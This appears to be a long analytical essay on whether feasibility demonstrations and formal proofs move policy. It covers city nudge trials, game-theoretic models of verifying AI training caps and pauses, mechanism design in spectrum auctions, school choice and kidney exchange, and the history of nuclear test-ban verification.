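Staff had not simply forgotten the results either. In 14 of the 15 cases where they said they remembered what a trial had found, they were right. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia. Somebody had to arrange for a new message to be sent again, and cities that did not adopt one generally sent nothing at all. The researchers also asked city officials, including staff behind 25 trials whose successful messages were not adopted, what would most help them to adopt such messages. The officials rated having decision-makers make it a priority as most helpful, and stronger evidence and reminders as least helpful.

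In the survey by Spohn and colleagues, the size of a programme's effect counted about five times as much as whether it fitted existing arrangements, but in the cities' real decisions, fit counted for more. The comparison is rough, because the two studies define fit differently and only the survey varied it at random. But officials answering a survey don't have to carry out the programmes they choose, so it makes sense that they would underrate the work involved. An official who says they would support a training cap once somebody proved it workable may also be underrating the work of carrying it out.

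### From tax letters to AI

None of these experiments tested a rule for AI developers. The closest in subject among those that DellaVigna and colleagues list is by Mehmood and others (2022), who gave 301 Pakistani deputy ministers training about AI. They measured the ministers' stated support for AI in policy, not whether the ministers decided to adopt anything. Most of the differences between a training cap and a letter suggest that a demonstration would have less effect on decisions about a cap.

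The first difference is that a training cap could require larger sacrifices than reminder letters. A municipality can send the letters cheaply and expects to collect more tax as a result, so a mayor needs only modest confidence in them to adopt them. A cap could reduce a country's income and perhaps its military strength, so the same gain in confidence would less often be enough for adoption. Hjort and colleagues warn that new beliefs may be less likely to lead to action when a policy is expensive, technically demanding or politically sensitive. The effect for a cap would therefore probably be smaller than 10 points.

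DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study of more ambitious policies. Wang and Yang (2022) examined 633 policies, including carbon trading, that China tried out in some regions first. The central government extended 54 per cent of them to the whole country. That is twice the rate for the US messages, but it doesn't show that good results persuaded the government. Officials did not choose the trial regions at random, and local politicians made extra efforts during the trials. The government may also have intended to extend many of the policies from the start.

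A mayor who regrets the letters can stop sending them, but a government that lets foreign inspectors into its data centres cannot take back what they learn, and one that pauses its developers may not recover their lead. Such a government will want to be surer before it acts, which is another reason to expect modest evidence to have a smaller effect than it had on the mayors. Strong evidence could have a larger effect, because officials who cannot try a rule and then drop it have more need of proof in advance. They may study a demonstration much more carefully than the mayors studied a short talk.

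Industry opposition should also make the real effect smaller. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they were not obviously politically sensitive, and the US cities had cleared political obstacles before their trials began. Neither study would probably have included a rule that a powerful industry could block. The mayors also heard one presenter at an event run by an organisation they trusted. Legislators considering a training cap would hear from companies with their own experts, and might distrust a demonstration by a group that campaigns for the cap. In the survey by Spohn and colleagues, unfavourable politics reduced support by 8.9 points, but real opposition is likely to matter more than opposition described in a survey.

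Governments considering a cap have to worry about what their rivals will do, which the mayors did not, so evidence that would persuade a mayor may not be enough to persuade them. But in an assurance game, where each government would accept a cap if it expected the others to, a public demonstration could also change what they expect of each other. The experiments could not measure that effect, so in this respect their results may understate what a demonstration can do.

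The attention AI receives could make evidence either more or less likely to change decisions. Many US cities abandoned good messages because nobody in charge made them a priority. Presidents and ministers discuss AI themselves, so a training cap is less likely to be dropped for that reason. A government whose leaders wanted a cap might act on good evidence more often than the cities did. But the session in Brazil could change decisions partly because it gave mayors information many of them lacked. Officials who follow AI closely have probably already heard of a prominent demonstration, so another briefing would add little.

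A government that wants a rule still has to assign someone to carry it out. If the pattern in the cities holds, a reporting duty added to checks that an agency already makes is more likely to last than a new international inspectorate, because the duty is like a change to an existing letter, while the inspectorate is more like a new mailing. DellaVigna and colleagues cite similar evidence from Kremer and others (2019), who studied projects funded by the US Agency for International Development. Projects that used existing distribution networks were three times as likely to spread widely as those that had to build their own, although they may also have been cheaper.

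The experiments also addressed a different doubt from the one a feasibility demonstration for AI often addresses, which is whether a rule can be enforced at all. Everyone knew that a municipality could post a letter, and the mayors learned how much difference it would make. If doubt about enforceability is what holds decision-makers back, removing it could change a decision that no estimate of benefits would change. Spohn and colleagues varied how easy a programme was to carry out, but this is only a partial substitute for testing doubt about feasibility, because a programme that needs extra staff is still possible.

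A version of their survey for AI could come closer. Researchers could describe training caps to legislators and their staff, randomly varying whether inspectors would catch a violation, whether China had agreed to the same limits and whether American companies objected. The answers would show which obstacle officials say matters most. To learn whether removing that obstacle changes what officials do, researchers would have to follow real decisions, as Hjort and colleagues did in Brazil.

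## Proofs that the incentives can hold, and what regulators did with them

The officials in those experiments saw evidence that a programme worked. A proof can instead address whether the people bound by a rule would have any reason to follow it. Economists write such proofs in mechanism design, the study of how to choose rules so that self-interested parties with private information produce a wanted result. Private information is what a party knows about its own costs and abilities but the designer does not. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats AI rules this way, with the regulator as the designer and the companies that provide models as the parties.

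A rule is incentive compatible if each party does best by acting as the designer intends, which often means reporting its private information truthfully. It meets the participation constraint if each party does at least as well by joining as by staying out. A rule that meets both conditions is incentive feasible.

Suppose a government allows one very large training run a year and sells the permit by sealed bids. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A company that values the permit at $10 million does best by bidding exactly that. Bidding more changes the result only if a rival has bid over $10 million, and the company would then pay more than the permit is worth to it. Bidding less doesn't lower the price the company pays if it wins, and could lose it a permit it would have bought for under $10 million. A company that bids its true value can't lose money, so the auction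 meets both conditions. If the government instead gave the permit to the company that claimed to need it most, every company would have a reason to exaggerate.

Mechanism design can also show that a desired result is impossible. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller and one buyer of a single object, neither of whom knows what it is worth to the other. They proved that if a trade is not certain in advance to be worthwhile, no rules can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider pays a subsidy. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, describe the theorem as proof that no rules can be incentive compatible, acceptable to both parties, free of subsidy and efficient all at once.

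Sellers gain by asking for too much and buyers by offering too little, so some worthwhile trades don't happen. If both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a trade is worthwhile in half of all cases. Under the best possible rules, trade happens only when the buyer's valuation is at least 0.25 above the seller's, which is about 28 per cent of cases.

Something similar could happen if the United States offered China concessions in return for a cap on training. Neither government knows how much the other values staying in the race, so each would overstate what it was giving up, and a deal that would benefit both might fail. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of agreement. The two governments could still agree, especially if both are sure that the gains are large.

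### How much detection restraint needs

Suppose two frontier developers agree to limit their training runs. In each period, a developer gets a payoff of 3 if both comply, 5 if it cheats while the other complies, and 1 if both race. Each developer has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning it values a payoff in the next period at 0.9 times the same payoff now. If one cheats, the other detects it with probability *d* in each period, and once it does, both race from then on.

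A developer that always restrains itself gets 3 + 3(0.9) + 3(0.9)² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. Racing for ever is worth 10 by the same sum. Let *V* be the value of cheating until the other developer finds out. The cheat gets 5 now. In the next period it is either in a race worth 10, with probability *d*, or still cheating, with probability 1 − *d*:

*V* = 5 + 0.9[10*d* + (1 − *d*)*V*]

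Solving for *V* gives:

*V* = (5 + 9*d*)/(0.1 + 0.9*d*)

Cheating is worth 50 if detection is impossible and 14 if it is certain. It is worth 30, the same as restraint, when the probability of detection, *d*, is one ninth, so restraint is the better choice once *d* exceeds about 0.11. A comparison over a single period gives the same answer. Cheating gains 2 now, while detection turns a future worth 30 into one worth 10, a loss of 18 after discounting. Restraint is therefore better when 18*d* is greater than 2.

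If developers value future cooperation enough, inspectors could miss cheating nearly eight times in nine and still deter it, so the detection equipment engineers are building would not need to catch most cheating. The penalty also needs no outside authority, because a developer that cheats loses the benefit of future cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.7, however, the probability of detection, *d*, would have to be at least 0.43, and with a factor below 0.5, even certain detection would not deter cheating.

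As in the assurance game, mutual racing is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

The result also depends on the assumption that the cheat will suffer from its rival's response, which may not be true if AI gives one developer a decisive victory. Suppose each period of cheating also brings a 10 per cent chance of an unbeatable lead, worth 100, before the rival can react. Cheating for one period is then worth 5 + 0.9[0.1 × 100 + 0.9(30 − 20*d*)], or 38.3 − 16.2*d*, so *d* has to be above 0.51 to deter cheating. If the chance is 20 per cent, cheating is the better choice even when detection is certain.

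*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a contest of this sort between two economies. Each values its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so pausing while the rival continues is always a loss. Early detection can help by reducing the cheat's chance of winning. In the model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), that chance is about 50 per cent if the other side notices quickly and much higher if it does not. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning the race 2 and losing it nothing, and a race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing. With a 50 per cent chance of winning, cheating is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 2, or 0.8, so the agreement holds. If a head start raises the chance to 70 per cent, cheating is worth 1.12 and the agreement fails.

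False alarms also weaken restraint. Let *f* be the probability in each period that inspectors report cheating when nobody has cheated, and let *d* be the probability that they report it when somebody has. With false alarms, an honest developer expects cooperation to break down eventually, so it has less to lose by cheating. The required *d* rises from 1/9 to 1/9 + 2*f*. If *f* is 0.05, *d* must be at least 0.21, and a false alarm will start a race after 20 periods on average, even if every developer is honest. Developers could agree to race for only five periods after an alarm and then return to restraint. But a shorter punishment deters less, so *d* would have to be at least 0.27 even without false alarms.

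Developers outside the agreement are a further problem, since inspectors may not know that they exist. If there is a 20 per cent chance in each period that an unknown company appears and sets off a race, the required *d* rises to about 0.39, because the two original developers have less reason to protect cooperation that somebody else will probably end.

### A pause that becomes harder to police

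The analysis so far has assumed that detection costs nothing and that the time available to respond to cheating stays the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) drops both assumptions in a model of a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. Keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, and a race is worth 1. If inspectors discover a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its programme and both race. A secret advance is therefore worth less on average than keeping the pause if inspectors have at least a 32 per cent chance of discovering it in time.

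Inspectors discover a secret programme in the country that is behind "in time" if they find it before that country catches up with the leader. A programme begun at the start of the pause would take 12 months to catch up. Both countries keep adding computing capacity during the pause while their AI capabilities stand still, so a programme begun a year later would take 8.6 months, and one begun after two years would take 5.7. As this time gets shorter, inspectors must monitor more intensively to keep the same chance of discovering the programme, and the extra monitoring eventually costs more than the countries gain from the pause.

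In Gan's example, the pause stops being worthwhile after almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months, but the countries never agree to pause if the cost doubles. Cheaper equipment could therefore make an agreement possible even if nobody's view of the danger changes, which makes this one of the better formal arguments for building prototypes.

The dates have little predictive value, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. A 32 per cent chance of discovery only makes cheating unprofitable. A country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 per cent of the time, and a government that feared a decisive defeat would probably want better protection.

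### Models of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how careful developers would be without any agreement. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precautions finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

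A safe success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses a level of precaution *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more teams (*n*) or more enmity between them (*e*).

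Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* is 2, meaning that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all precautions:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
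| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. But the teams cannot make an agreement, so they can use information only to compete. The result is therefore a weaker argument against inspections than against revealing each developer's progress while leaving them all free to race.

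In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. They wrote after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing in September 2026, and ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time, and safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a company at full speed. Once the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits.

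Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if they raced, and by 5 per cent if they kept pace with safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, pacing is worth more to both companies when that risk is above 5 per cent a year. Even then, each might gain by racing while the other paces. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of these two outcomes, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, only pacing is when the risk is high, and both are possible in between.

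When the risk is in the middle range, showing companies that they can rely on each other's restraint might change what they do, as in the assurance game between governments. When the risk is low, this assurance would not help. The companies in the model count their own lost profits but not the harm to everyone else, so they may race at a level of risk that the public would reject.

Pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour openness about companies' internal capabilities. They differ from Armstrong and colleagues mainly because companies in their model can respond to what they learn by slowing down again or ending cooperation, while teams in the older model choose their precautions only once.

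Experiments with simplified races show how players respond to their position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player chooses in every round between a safe step of length 1 and an unsafe one of length 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, then ends with probability 0.2 after each round. The paper's finding that falling behind drives unsafe development suggests that information about who is ahead may be most dangerous when the player who is behind has it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models used more extreme strategies than people did in the same game, so simulations with such models may poorly predict what human decision-makers would do.

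### An auction for safer models

Other researchers assume a regulator that can already keep unsafe models off the market. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) first considers a minimum safety standard that every model must meet before release. It proves that a company will spend exactly what the standard requires, and only if releasing the model is worth more than that, so no company has a reason to exceed the minimum.

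They then add a prize. The regulator pairs the approved models at random and rewards the safer model in each pair, perhaps with a tax credit or a faster release. Companies pay to make their models safer whether they win or lose, which makes this an all-pay auction. Bornstein and colleagues prove that companies taking part will spend more than the standard requires, and that those that value the prize most will spend the most.

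For example, suppose the standard costs $50 million to meet. The companies taking part value the prize at anything from nothing to $40 million, spread evenly, and one of them values it at $20 million. That company does best by spending $55 million, which gives it an even chance of beating its rival. If it values releasing its model at $47 million, it would lose $3 million under the minimum standard, so it would stay out. In the auction, it expects to gain $57 million, made up of $47 million from the release and half the $20 million value of the prize, so it takes part for an expected profit of $2 million.

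Bornstein and colleagues compared the two systems in simulations, drawing the companies' valuations at random from two assumed distributions. The auction raised participation by up to 15 per cent and spending on compliance by up to 20 per cent. These results come from equations that assume companies follow the best strategy, so they don't show how real companies would behave.

The theorem also requires that safer models cost more. Bornstein and colleagues tested this by training image classifiers to identify a person's gender. When they raised the share of faces from a minority group in the training data from 5 to 50 per cent, a measure of unequal error rates between groups fell from about 22.6 to 9.4. More balanced data is expensive to collect, so greater fairness cost more in this case.

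The idea that a regulator could measure a frontier model's safety as a single number is harder to accept. Bornstein and colleagues assume that companies and the regulator test models on data from the same source, so that their scores agree. But a company that knows what the tests look like may spend its money on passing them instead of making its model safer. The auction would then reward the company that prepared best for the tests.

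The regulator must also have the power to block a release and something valuable to offer as a prize.

### Whether AI regulators have used these results

No AI regulator appears to have adopted a rule because of one of these proofs. Bornstein and colleagues hope their work will help give governments a solution, but they do not report that any government has used it. The latest theoretical work has tended to follow policy proposals rather than prompt them. Fudenberg and Koh responded to Amodei's call for pacing, and Gan tested a plan for a US-China pause that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already published.

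California has come closest to a rule that resembles a designed mechanism. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent audits of AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), companies do not need an audit to do business in the state, but having one can help limit their liability for harm. A company therefore has a reason to get an audit if the legal protection is worth more to it than the audit costs, which is effectively a participation constraint.

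Neither of the laws' sponsors credited a proof about companies' incentives. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that companies could not be left to "grade [their] own homework". Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said that it put into law a main recommendation of the governor's panel of AI experts, according to La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado*, so expert advice may well have shaped that law.

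### Spectrum, schools and kidneys

Regulators outside AI have used mechanism design, and in the best-known cases economists worked directly with the people in charge. These authorities already had something valuable to hand out and wanted a better way to do it.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) once awarded licences to use radio frequencies through slow administrative proceedings. In 1982, Congress replaced these with lotteries, which drew nearly 400,000 applications for mobile phone licences, many from people hoping for a windfall. Congress then ordered the FCC to hold auctions. Most of the academic economists who worked on the auctions became involved after that decision, because neither the FCC nor the likely bidders had experience with them. The FCC hired one economist as an adviser, and the bidders hired others, including Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson.

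The economists could point to other countries' mistakes. McAfee's *Auction Design for the Real World* describes a sale in New Zealand where bidders made simultaneous sealed offers for several similar licences. One bidder offered $401,000 for each of six licences and won only one. A seventh licence, which it had not bid on, went to a company that had offered about $255,000. In the ascending auction the FCC chose, bidding stays open on all the licences while prices rise, so a bidder losing one can switch to another.

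Theorists proved that, under certain conditions, such an auction gives the licences to the bidders who value them most. According to *Sealed-bid versus ascending spectrum auctions*, the licences must be substitutes for one another, bidders must always bid for whichever set looks most profitable at current prices, and prices must rise in small steps. If licences are worth more together than separately, a bidder risks paying for part of a package that is of little use without the rest. The proofs cited in the paper date from 1999 and 2004, after the FCC had chosen its design, so earlier and less complete theory must have guided that choice. Economists at the California Institute of Technology also tested auction rules in the laboratory, and the FCC later paid for experiments comparing its original design with auctions for packages of licences.

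The first auction, in July 1994, lasted five days and sold ten licences for $617 million. *Money Out of Thin Air*, by Peter Cramton, one of the economists who had advised bidders, calls it an excellent example of applying economic theory to a practical problem. The Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions Spectrum Series* (2024) quotes an award citation that credits Evan Kwerel, an economist at the FCC, with conceiving and carrying out the auctions and basing them on many of Milgrom and Wilson's theories. It also reports that Milgrom later wrote that Kwerel's contribution was so great that he could properly have shared their Nobel Prize. Theory seems to have influenced how the FCC sold licences, but that influence depended on an official who understood the theory and a Congress that had already chosen auctions.

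Boston's public schools already assigned pupils through a central system, but some parents got worse results by ranking schools honestly. The system first tried to place each child in the school the parents had ranked first. A child who missed that place might then find the second choice filled by children who had ranked it first. Parents who understood this could do better by not ranking a popular school first.

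Deferred acceptance, the system that replaced it, works in rounds. Each child applies to the first school on their list, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity. Rejected children apply to their next choice, and each school compares its new applicants with those it has provisionally kept, some of whom may lose their places. The process ends when there are no new applications. Applying to a school in a later round does not weaken a child's claim to a place there, so parents cannot gain by misstating their preferences. Economists had proved this property, which they call strategy-proofness.

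The contact with Boston began by chance. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues recall in *The Boston Public School Match* that a Boston Globe reporter approached them after two of them published a theoretical paper on school choice in 2003. The newspaper then described the difficulties the city's school assignment system caused parents. In July 2005, the Boston School Committee voted for deferred acceptance, which the superintendent had recommended.

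The economists supported the theorem with records of what parents had done. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (2006) reports that some parents paid close attention to how many places each school had, while others did not. Many children left without a place could have had one of their choices if their parents had ranked the schools differently. That made the old system unfair to families who did not know how to rank schools strategically, and Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues call this unfairness "a critical argument" in the decision to change the system.

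The economists are not neutral about their own influence, but their account is fairly specific. They say the proof mattered because it bore on fairness, which the committee already cared about. The proof alone could not have settled the choice, since a rival system, top trading cycles, was also strategy-proof.

England made the type of system that Boston had used illegal in 2007, and Chicago also moved to a system that was harder to manipulate. Pathak and Sönmez later developed a way to compare how easily parents can manipulate different systems, which they say supports these changes. Officials had already acted by then, which suggests that they can see the problem without a formal proof.

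In a kidney exchange, patients who cannot use their own willing donors' kidneys may be able to swap donors. Doctors in Rhode Island carried out the first exchange in the United States in 2000, after noticing two patient-donor pairs who could help each other. Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver then designed a way to find exchanges among many pairs at several hospitals. They studied its theoretical properties, and their simulations suggested that larger exchanges would produce substantially more transplants and better matches.

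In *A Kidney Exchange Clearinghouse in New England*, the economists Roth, Sönmez and Ünver write that they and two transplant specialists, Francis Delmonico and Susan Saidman, proposed a regional exchange. The Renal Transplant Oversight Committee of New England approved it in September 2004. The year before, 3,436 patients in the United States had died while waiting for a kidney. Roth later wrote that discussions with Delmonico about the economists' proposal soon led to the New England programme. But doctors had already begun to arrange exchanges, and databases for finding them had started in Ohio and Baltimore. Organised exchange would therefore probably have developed without the economists, but perhaps later and with fewer matches.

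Kidney exchange needed more than approval to spread. Ashlagi and Roth (2020), in *Kidney Exchange*, attribute its spread largely to continued attention to operational details as new obstacles appeared. One obstacle was that transplants are profitable, so many hospitals kept the patient-donor pairs they could match themselves and sent only the difficult cases to the exchange, which reduced the total number of transplants. The original theory had concentrated on the incentives of patients and their donors. A proof that two governments would keep to a pause in AI development could have the same gap if it left out the incentives of the companies that run the data centres.

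## Nuclear test bans and the effect of better verification

Governments have argued since the 1950s about whether they could verify a ban on nuclear tests. Detection has improved greatly since then, so the record shows what governments decided about a ban as verification became easier.

By the mid-1950s, fallout from atmospheric tests had made a test ban a popular cause. The United States and the Soviet Union were both willing to discuss one, but the Americans wanted a working control system in place before any ban, while the Soviets wanted the ban first. Barth writes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that President Eisenhower refused to hold political talks until scientists had agreed on a monitoring system. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but he accepted technical talks in May 1958.

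### The Conference of Experts

Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the oceans from sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion sends out only seismic waves, as earthquakes do. The scientists accepted one way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every seismic station, while an earthquake should first move it down at some.

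The experts had records of only one contained underground nuclear explosion, a US test of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). The two sides bargained over the size of the monitoring network (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton events would take about 650 stations, while the Soviets proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, which it expected to identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would visit the sites of the remaining events, which the experts estimated at 20 to 100 a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reported that each visit would mean searching 40 to 80 square miles.

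For weeks the Soviet delegation resisted using aircraft to collect radioactive debris, probably because it feared spying, but it eventually accepted flights over Soviet territory in Soviet aircraft with foreign observers on board. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, his account for the CIA, Scoville took this concession as strong proof that sound technical evidence would move the Soviets because they wanted an agreement. If he was right, the evidence persuaded a government that was already in favour of an agreement.

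The experts reported that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. The next day, Eisenhower proposed that negotiations begin on 31 October, and offered to stop US tests for a year from that date if the Soviets also stopped. He had made the experts' agreement a condition of political talks, so their finding probably led to the negotiations, but it did not produce a treaty.

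### New data and muffled explosions

In January 1959, US negotiators presented seismic data from underground tests held in Nevada the previous October. They concluded that the Geneva network would reliably identify only explosions above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales write that the true number was approximately zero.

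Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then proposed a way to cheat. If a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of being crushed, and the seismic signal could be up to 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton explosion could look like a one-kiloton explosion. A US government panel thought a tenfold reduction was more likely. The practical difficulties became clear only later. In 1962, engineers planning to test the idea expected to need a year and $3.2 million to prepare a cavity for an explosion of just a tenth of a kiloton. By 1965 they had exceeded that budget and had not begun to build the cavity.

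When the experts met again in November 1959, they disagreed along national lines about the instruments, the theory and the treatment of the data. American scientists calculated that a one-kiloton explosion would register as magnitude 3.65, and that about 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger. The Soviets put the magnitude at 4.2 and the number of larger earthquakes at 3,000 a year. A formula that seismologists later derived for the Nevada site gives a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two estimates.

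Barth found no evidence in the official records that the scientists disbelieved their own arguments. Hans Bethe, for example, was a prominent American supporter of a test ban, yet he defended the theory of muffled explosions against Soviet criticism. There were so few data that honest experts could choose between defensible methods, and each delegation preferred the ones that suited its government. More data would eventually settle the questions about earthquakes and magnitudes, but could not settle how much risk of cheating was acceptable. Richards and Zavales point out that this was a political question, which governments kept putting to technical experts.

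### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The dispute narrowed to how many inspections a year the Soviet Union would allow on its territory. The United States asked for 20 in early 1961, but for only 8 to 10 by the end of 1962. Research helped lower the number. American seismologists had believed that the Soviet Union had about 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, the threshold above which the United States had proposed to ban tests, but better records showed about 40. Khrushchev would accept only two or three inspections, however, so a gap remained.

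The same findings could also support different policies. In March 1962, British and American experts agreed on a joint assessment of what each country could detect from outside the Soviet Union. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* predicted that Britain might use the assessment to argue for relying on monitoring from outside. The department did not think the assessment justified dropping its demand for international control of underground tests.

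In the summer of 1963, the three powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty has no inspections, because each country could watch for such tests with its own instruments. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric and ocean tests in April 1959, but Khrushchev rejected it. By 1963, alarm about fallout had grown, the United States had become less interested in very large warheads, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. Scientists' ability to detect tests therefore seems to have determined which ones the treaty covered, but politics seems to have determined when the governments signed it. Not all scares have this effect, and Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that Cold War false alarms did much to make governments more open to arms control.

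Richards and Zavales think the perceived weakness of seismology did much to prevent a comprehensive ban, which the leaders on both sides apparently wanted. But there were other obstacles. President Kennedy would probably have lacked the Senate votes for a comprehensive treaty even if Khrushchev had agreed to enough inspections. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the partial treaty only on four conditions, one of which was an extensive programme of underground tests. They wanted these tests to improve the US arsenal, and better seismometers would not have changed that.

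Later events support this reading. In the early 1960s, seismologists discovered a much better way to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. When the two produce equally large waves through the earth's deep interior, the earthquake's surface waves are, on average, more than six times as large. By the late 1960s, detection had reached the level that the United States had wanted in 1963. Governments kept testing underground anyway, conducting more than 1,500 tests in the three decades after the early negotiations. If poor detection had been what prevented a ban, one would expect negotiators to have at least returned seriously to the subject around 1970. They took it up again only briefly in the late 1970s, and then not until 1994.

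### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. They did not ratify it until 1990 because they could not agree on how to verify it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. The Reagan administration also accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit.

Some of the suspicion arose because seismic waves from the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, are stronger than waves from an explosion of the same size in Nevada. The formulas that Richards and Zavales cite give a magnitude of about 6.1 for a permitted 150-kiloton test at the Soviet site. Applying the Nevada formula to that magnitude would give a yield of about 470 kilotons.

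In October 1985, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov told his American colleague Frank von Hippel that the Soviet Union would let foreigners set up seismometers around the site. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) calls this an astonishing reversal of Soviet secrecy. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group already promoting such a project, arranged it with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Its scientists installed the first instruments in July 1986, and Thomas Cochran, who led the group's work, hoped to show that monitoring stations for a test ban were possible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). In September 1987, American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions to measure the stations' sensitivity.

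The two governments then ran a joint verification experiment in 1988, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They compared seismic readings with measurements from the method the United States preferred, which uses a buried cable that the shock wave crushes as it spreads. In 1990, they agreed on verification procedures for the 1974 treaty and ratified it.

Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект*, credit the scientists with restarting stalled negotiations by showing that mutual monitoring worked and that the accusations against the Soviet Union were mistaken. The order of events supports only part of this. The Soviet government offered to admit the seismometers before any were installed, so the stations cannot have caused its change of mind about secrecy. The stations also did not lead the United States to accept a test ban. The Soviet Union had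 stopped testing in August 1985 and invited the Americans to do the same, but the Reagan administration refused and kept testing after the stations were running. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), who were participants, write in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* that major policy changes generally follow long struggles by coalitions, to which scientists contributed.

The demonstrations are more likely to have influenced ratification of the 1974 treaty, because the stated objection to ratifying it was about verification, and that objection was dropped after the two governments had tried out the methods together. But both countries had already observed the treaty for years, so ratifying it meant giving up little, whereas a comprehensive ban would have ended their test programmes.

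### The comprehensive treaty and the US Senate

Formal negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in Geneva in January 1994. By then the Cold War was over, and the United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing. The United Nations adopted the treaty in September 1996. The treaty's monitoring system includes 170 seismic stations, about as many as the experts had proposed in 1958. Only 50 send data continuously, but Richards and Zavales expect these 50 to detect smaller events than the 1958 experts thought their whole network could. Members can also request on-site inspections once the treaty is in force.

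In October 1999, the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against, short of the 67 needed to approve it. Nearly all Democrats voted for it and nearly all Republicans against. Opponents argued that other countries could hide very small tests and that the United States might need to test its own ageing weapons to be sure they still worked. The first objection is hard to answer completely because the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, and some will always be too small for a monitoring network to detect.

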